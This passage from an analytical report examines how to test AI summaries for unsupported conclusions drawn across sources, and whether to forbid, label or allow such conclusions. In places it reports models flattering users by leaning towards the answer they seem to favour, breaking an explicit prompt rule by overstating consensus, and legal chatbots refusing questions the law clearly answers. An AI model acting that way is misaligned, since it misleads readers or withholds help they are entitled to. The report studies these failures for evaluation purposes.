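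Clearer guidelines would help, but they can also raise agreement simply by dictating the answer. If the guidelines state that "and" never implies a cause, kappa will rise, but the test will miss summaries that use "and" to imply a cause their sources never stated. Where annotators still disagree after training, the tester should keep the split (such as three to two) instead of forcing a single answer, and check whether the detector is also less certain about those sentences.

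### Matched pairs

A detector could score well on real text by learning that sentences with "because" or "reflecting" are often faulty. That shortcut is harder to use on matched pairs, where two versions of a sentence differ only in a linking word or one added inference, much as MontageLie changes only the order of events.

A direct test could be modelled on *ForceBench*, from *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 198 pairs consists of a claim that a cited passage supports and a slightly stronger claim that the same passage doesn't support. For example, one passage reports that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim is that they were. Two research assistants reviewed each of the 433 candidates, and 150 failed. The reviewers' agreement before they settled their differences was 0.78, measured by kappa.

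A judge fails a pair if it scores the stronger claim as high as the weaker one or higher. Four models failed 47.2% of the time when asked an ordinary question about support, and 24.5% when told to consider how strong a claim the passage justified. Counting the words a claim shared with its passage failed on 32.8% of pairs. The comparison is a bit unfair to the models, which had only a few possible scores and so tied more often. Still, if counting words can beat an ordinary prompt, matched pairs don't fully prevent a detector from succeeding on surface features.

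*ForceBench* also excludes conclusions that combine several sources, so a test for improper synthesis needs new pairs. They should vary the sources as well as the sentence. Suppose one source reports that Harwick's museum opened a café in 2016, and another that its library opened one in 2017:

| Sentence | Sources report only the two openings | A source also reports that the library was copying the museum |
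|---|---|---|
| The museum opened a café in 2016, and the library opened one in 2017. | Accept | Accept |
| The museum opened a café in 2016, so the library opened one in 2017. | Flag | Accept |

A detector that flags every "so" gets three of the four cases right, and so does one that ignores the sentence and flags every case where the sources contain no link. The tester should therefore give credit only when a detector gets all four right, which random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of doing.

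To test for an added inference, the faulty version might be "Unemployment was 5% in 2018 and 9% in 2020, reflecting the loss of the mill". The clean version needs a sourced phrase of about the same length, or the detector can succeed by flagging the longer sentence. The same person should write both versions, and some pairs should consist of a faulty sentence from a real summary and an editor's repair of it.

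A tester can't use pairs to measure how often improper synthesis occurs, because the tester decides how many faulty sentences to include. Measuring the frequency requires a random sample of real summaries, labelled by people.

### Why better tracing isn't detection

Claim-anchored summarisation makes the sources of a sentence much easier to find. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system in which a model splits each source document into short claims and copies a quotation for each one. A program then locates the quotations in the documents. The system groups equivalent claims from different documents, selects the groups worth including, and has a model write the summary. Each sentence ends with the labels of the groups it uses, so it can be traced to specific passages.

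Guan tested the tracing on 450 statements that had support in at least two documents. The system found 64% of the supporting sources, against 38% for an earlier method that also selects passages before writing. Its citations were also correct more often (75% against 61%), so it didn't find the extra sources by citing everything. Without grouping equivalent claims, it found only 31% of the sources.

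But the statements came from the test's reference data and already had support, so the system had no new conclusions to detect. The system also groups claims that mean the same thing. This can show that two newspapers both reported the loss of 400 jobs, but improper synthesis usually joins two different facts.

The system could correctly trace an improper synthesis to its sources. A sentence may draw on several groups, so the writing model could produce "The closure drove unemployment to 9%" and label it with the mill's group and the unemployment group, both of which would lead to the right passages. Guan says explicitly that the guarantee covers which passages a sentence is traced to, not whether they support it. A later step checks whether the passages entail the whole sentence and each atomic fact in it. That step might catch "drove", but it should pass "The mill closed in 2019 and unemployment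 was 9% the following year".

Tracing would still save a reviewer time. People took 9 seconds to verify a claim from this system, and 31 seconds when the citation pointed to a whole document. A reviewer who sees the two Harwick passages side by side can quickly notice that neither mentions the other's subject. The labels also show which sentences draw on more than one group, and those are the ones to read first.

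### What a flag is worth

In this invented example, a detector checks 1,000 sentences, 40 of which contain improper synthesis. It finds 70% of those 40 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Improper synthesis | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28 | 96 | 124 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 864 | 876 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 28 of the 124 flags (23%) are right. On a balanced test with 500 faulty sentences and 500 acceptable ones, the same detector would raise 350 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so 88% would be right. Both percentages are correct, but an editor using the detector would find only 23% of its flags right.

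Automatically removing the sentences this detector flags would be a bad idea, because it would delete 96 acceptable sentences along with 28 faulty ones and leave 12 faulty ones in place. Many of the acceptable sentences deleted would probably be ones that properly explain how facts are connected, since those look most like improper synthesis. For even half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 3% of acceptable sentences.

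Human review is more promising. At five minutes a sentence, reviewing the 124 flagged sentences takes about ten hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. But about three flags in four are false alarms, so a reviewer may start dismissing flags out of habit. Mixing in some unflagged sentences, without telling the reviewer which they are, would help measure this effect and estimate how many faulty sentences the detector misses. The unflagged sample would have to be fairly large, because only one unflagged sentence in 73 is faulty.

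Checking only conclusions would make each flag more likely to be right, because improper synthesis should be more common in conclusions than in sentences about dates and places. Singha Roy and colleagues found that every system materially overstated at least 22% of its main conclusions on every set of questions. That rate may not apply to improper synthesis, because a valid conclusion derived from the sources wouldn't count as overstatement, while a finding that exaggerated its only source could. If 22% of conclusions did contain improper synthesis, about two-thirds of this detector's flags would be right.

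### Scoring well by copying or saying little

A system that copies sentences from its sources will state few new conclusions, and automatic measures may score it higher for copying. B and colleagues found that SummaC, an entailment-based measure, consistently gave higher scores to summaries made of extracted sentences than to summaries that a model had written or rewritten. But copying doesn't prevent improper synthesis, because a system can place a copied sentence about the mill's closure next to one about 9% unemployment and leave readers to infer that the closure caused the unemployment.

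A system can also avoid this fault by leaving out anything difficult. Guan found that the new system's advantage in faithfulness shrank when summaries covered less of their sources, because any system can write a few safe, repetitive sentences. Similarly, Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that legal chatbots avoid unsupported claims when they refuse to answer, but also withhold information that the law clearly supports.

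The test therefore also needs to measure coverage. Some source sets should include a regional economist who connects the mill with unemployment, and a summary that omits this connection should lose points. Testers should compare systems whose summaries cover about the same share of the sources' main points.

Evaluators should report the share of summaries with at least one improper synthesis as well as the rate per sentence. A system could halve the per-sentence rate by adding ten accurate but irrelevant sentences to a ten-sentence summary.

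## Choosing whether to forbid, label or allow a new conclusion

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold tightens blood vessels in the fingers and stops blood flow. Swanson got the idea by combining two sets of medical articles that didn't cite each other. Wikipedia's synthesis clause forbids combining sources this way, and Swanson's proposal is probably the best argument that doing so can be worthwhile.

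### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The reasoning links fish oil (A) to Raynaud's (C) through changes in the blood (B):

- A to B: 25 articles supported the claim that fish oil in the diet changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous (thick) and its platelets less likely to clump.
- B to C: 34 articles dealt with how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. People with the syndrome tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily.
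- A to C: fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

Swanson did this by hand, starting from the articles' titles, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. Clarivate describes how he then used its Science Citation Index to check that nobody had already linked fish oil with Raynaud's. Unlike Wikipedia editors, who search the literature for an argument so they can defend a sentence, Swanson hoped not to find one. He called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

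The conclusion doesn't follow logically from the articles. Aspirin lowers fever, and people with pneumonia have fevers, but aspirin doesn't cure pneumonia. In the same way, fish oil could make the blood less viscous without relieving Raynaud's syndrome. So Swanson's idea was a hypothesis that needed a trial.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial at Albany Medical College. Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. They cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. At the start, the researchers could trigger attacks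 in 11 patients with this form who took fish oil and 9 who took olive oil. Later, they could no longer trigger attacks in 5 of the 11 and 1 of the 9.

The researchers gave that last difference a p-value of 0.05, meaning a 5% chance of a gap at least this large if fish oil did nothing. Fisher's exact test, which is standard for groups this small, gives about 0.16 for the same counts. The other measurements also favoured fish oil, so the trial is encouraging, but it is a small basis for medical advice. PeaceHealth's patient page, *Raynaud’s Disease (Holistic)*, cites only one trial for fish oil, apparently this one. It reports the 5 of 11 figure but not the 1 of 9.

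Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial's early results as support for the broader claim that separate literatures can be a source of new knowledge. One success shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that started from Raynaud's and ranked everything connected to it through shared terms. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more refined score put it 1,512th. The ranking shows how many A-B-C chains a program can produce, and an AI model could write a plausible paragraph about any of them. It isn't a fair test of Swanson's judgment, because the list included links that researchers already knew and Swanson hadn't searched in this way.

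If Wikipedia had existed in 1985, an editor couldn't have added Swanson's idea to it, even with the word "might". Putting the facts about fish oil next to the facts about Raynaud's would also have broken the rule, because readers would have drawn the conclusion themselves. Both are forbidden because volunteer editors can't judge an unpublished medical argument. Once Swanson had published the idea in a journal, an editor could have reported that he proposed it, so the rule would only have made readers wait. Leaving a conclusion out of an AI-written summary can do more harm, because there may be no author who goes on to publish it elsewhere.

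### One inference, two readers

Suppose two people in 1985 could have given Swanson's 59 articles to an AI model. A patient asks what the articles report about treating Raynaud's, and a researcher asks for ideas worth testing. The answer "Fish oil might help" would be good for the researcher but would mislead the patient, who would assume that doctors had studied it. Adding the conclusion is a fault only in the patient's case, because the patient didn't ask for a new one. The researcher could still object if the reasoning were poor.

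Whoever sets up the model can forbid new conclusions, have the model label them, or allow them freely. The two sets of articles might then lead to these sentences:

| Policy | What the summary might contain |
|---|---|
| Forbid | People with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. |
| Label | Inference, not stated in any of the articles: fish oil might help, because it reduces both problems. |
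| Allow | Fish oil deserves a trial in Raynaud's patients, because it acts on several of their blood abnormalities. |

Under the first policy, fish oil doesn't appear at all in a summary about Raynaud's, because no article about the syndrome mentions it.

### Forbidding new conclusions

Forbidding new conclusions suits encyclopedias and any summary that a publisher presents as what the sources say. Readers can check each claim by looking for one passage that contains it. The original author is responsible for whether a finding is correct, and the summary's publisher is responsible for reporting it accurately. But readers lose any useful connection that the sources' authors missed, and may not realise that anything is missing.

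A ban on new conclusions also can't make a summary neutral. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues gave a model the same prompt, without requesting any slant, and two different selections from 280 papers on changing food systems. The model wrote a mainstream, technocratic review from the papers it had chosen. When it used the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, it wrote a critical review that addressed power.

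Both reviews may have been faithful to their papers, since a fair summary of critical papers will be critical. But readers are misled if they take either review as a description of the whole field. A review can give that impression without stating it, so someone who checks every sentence against its source could miss the problem. The publisher should at least explain who chose the sources and how. This is one careful case study by researchers who knew the subject and compared the reviews themselves, and it doesn't measure how often the choice of sources changes a review's message.

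### Labelling the system's own conclusions

Labelling suits readers who want ideas but need to know which ones have a published source. With an "inferred" label, a researcher in 1985 could have followed up the fish-oil hypothesis and a patient could have ignored it. "Reported" and "inferred" would usually be enough for readers, who don't need the six labels proposed above for evaluators.

Labels require readers to trust that the model has correctly separated reported claims from inferences. A wrong label can do more harm than no label, because someone who sees an inference marked "reported" has less reason to check it. Labels also interrupt the text, and if nearly every sentence has one, people will stop reading the labels.

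Labelling new conclusions makes responsibility harder to settle than banning them does. The sources' authors still answer for what they reported, but the label "the system's own conclusion" doesn't name anyone who would correct a mistake. Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 experts on medical reviews for *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*. One of them, a journal editor, said that journals ask authors to correct errors, and didn't understand how that would work with a model. An organisation that publishes labelled inferences should therefore name a person who will answer for them.

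Another expert wanted a banner "with blasting colors" to warn that a model had written the review, but that wouldn't show readers which sentences to be careful about. A third, who had worked on a review of the same topic, complained that the model's version "made jumps to conclusions that we did not find evidence for". The models dated from early 2023 or before and wrote without any source documents, so their mistakes aren't a good guide to current systems, but the question of who corrects the record remains.

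King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, asks for much more detail than a label. King wants every scientific claim to carry a machine-readable record of the evidence used, the deductions made and the uncertainty that remains. The record should also "distinguish human and machine contributions". King is writing about machines that form and test hypotheses, where the record would show how the machine got from the evidence to its conclusion. A summary needs a slightly different distinction, between what its sources support and what was added. Knowing who wrote a sentence doesn't tell the reader whether a source supports it, because a model can accurately report a published result and a human editor can add an unpublished conclusion.

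### A test with labels on every statement

Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for such labels when they tested three AI tools in summer 2026: NotebookLM, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5). They gave each tool all 102 articles, which mention the Spanish plume, and told it to write a critical review on ten themes without using the web or outside knowledge. Each tool had to cite a page for every claim and label every statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. Where the evidence was missing, it had to write "Not established by the provided sources."

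Two experts scored the reviews without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A had led the published human review of the same articles, and Reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on it. They rated each theme from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including veracity and insight.

| Reviewer | Tool | Veracity | Insight | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 |
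| A | Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 |
| A | Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 |
| B | NotebookLM | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| B | Codex | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| B | Claude Code | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the reviews were largely accurate but contained little insight. Reviewer B's marks fit this conclusion well, but Reviewer A gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight, almost as much as for veracity. The two reviewers gave the same mark only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, so the table is weak evidence about which tool is best.

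Both expert reviewers independently found the labels unclear. The prompt didn't define "inference across articles", so Codex and Claude Code each wrote their own definition, and NotebookLM had none. Even with definitions, some statements would be hard to label. Suppose one article calculates that the air in a plume came from Spain, another only assumes it, and the summary says that the air usually comes from Spain. That sentence draws on a finding and an interpretation, and "usually" is an inference. Al Kalbani and colleagues don't report how many labels were right, so the test doesn't show how often the tools passed off an inference as a finding.

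The prompt also forbade the tools to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but all three overstated how far the articles agreed, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". A model can easily overstate agreement by accident, because it can find the same claim in several articles without accounting for the others that don't discuss it.

A correct label wouldn't have made every statement true. One review described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A reader who checked one of those articles would have found the same claim, and only an expert was likely to notice the mistake.

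The most promising result came from the last theme, on what researchers should study next. Claude Code listed the gaps that authors had pointed out, then separately listed those it had inferred from what the articles lacked. Reviewer A rated this answer highest and noted that only this answer showed where its gaps came from. Reviewer B rated the three answers about equally. Two lists are easier to read than a label on every sentence, and readers are less likely to misunderstand what each label means.

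The inferred gaps were also useful. Codex and Claude Code came close to several recommendations in the published human review, such as tracing where the air came from and studying plumes that produced no storms. NotebookLM repeated only gaps that authors had already stated, and partly matched only one recommendation. A strict ban on inference would have pushed Codex and Claude Code towards an answer like NotebookLM's. The prompt did give them some help, because four of its ten themes reflected concerns from the human review.

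### Allowing new conclusions

Someone who commissions an analysis usually wants a conclusion. If Harwick's council asks why unemployment rose, a summary won't help much if it only repeats the date of the mill's closure and the two unemployment rates. A good analyst would compare the 400 lost jobs with the size of the workforce, look for other causes and argue for an answer. The council can't check that answer by finding it in a source, so it has to assess the reasoning. Whoever signs the analysis, not Source 1's author, is responsible for the claim about unemployment, even if a footnote cites Source 1.

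Some research on AI summaries adopts this permissive aim without explaining how it affects the citations. In *LLMs4Synthesis*, Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2024) had models combine the abstracts of five papers into a paragraph of up to 200 words. They define the task as combining sources "to produce new insights or understanding", but also require that readers be able to trace every claim back to the abstracts. These requirements conflict if an abstract must state the whole claim, because a new insight would not appear in any of them. A looser reading, which requires only that each part of a claim be traceable, would allow "the closure drove unemployment to 9%".

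Their prompt leaves unclear whether the model may draw new conclusions. They instruct it to support each claim with citations such as "(3,5)" and to add no further information, but they don't mention new insights. Their nine quality criteria include correctness and integration, but none covers marking which claims are new. A reader who sees "(3,5)" after a sentence can't tell whether papers 3 and 5 both reported the claim or the model combined one fact from each to infer it.

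Allowing new conclusions also leaves more room for a summary to lean towards what the user wants to hear. Lahlou and colleagues found that commercial models took them further in whatever direction they seemed to favour. A council that hints that it blames the mill may therefore get a well-written case against the mill. Lahlou and colleagues believe that better prompts can fix most such problems, but only if the user knows the field well enough to notice them, and people get that knowledge by reading the literature they had hoped to have summarized. If they are right, allowing new conclusions is safest for experts, who need a summary least.

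### Do restrictive instructions work?

The obvious way to forbid new conclusions is to tell the model to state only what its sources state. No published experiment seems to have compared how many conclusions a model adds when it summarizes the same documents with and without this instruction. The closest evidence is Peters and Chin-Yee's study of single-source summaries, in which asking models to be accurate made their summaries less accurate. The same might not happen when a model combines several sources.

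The Spanish plume test shows that a model can break an explicit rule, but it doesn't show how many more conclusions the model would have added without the rule. Al Kalbani and colleagues think their rules made the tools cautious, because every rule about evidence penalised unsupported statements and none rewarded justified interpretations. That is plausible, but they tried only one prompt and ran each tool once. They also suggest that quoting became the safest way to comply. Claude Code did quote extensively, but Codex quoted nothing and NotebookLM used only two quotations, both with errors. One was a sentence from a referee's comment that NotebookLM attributed to the article.

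Having a model select passages before it writes may do more to make a summary's claims easier to trace to their sources than to stop the model from adding conclusions. Guan's system works this way and improves tracing, but its writing model can still join two passages with an unsupported "because". Hirsch and colleagues gave an agent extracts from web pages instead of other agents' notes. Neither they nor Guan counted new conclusions separately.

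A stricter method is to leave out the combined summary. In another part of the plume test, the tools filled in a table with one row per article, each including a quotation and its page number. A row about one article gives the model little opportunity to combine it with another, and a program can check the quotations. All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude Code's appeared word for word in the right article, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101.

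But the tools still had to interpret each article to fill in the other columns, and they did this much less reliably. One column showed whether the article described a prefrontal trough, a weather feature that the human reviewers had recorded in only seven of the 102 articles. NotebookLM found six of those seven but also reported the feature in 33 other articles. Codex found only one of the seven, with no false reports. The reader also still has to compare 102 rows, which is most of the work a summary was supposed to save.
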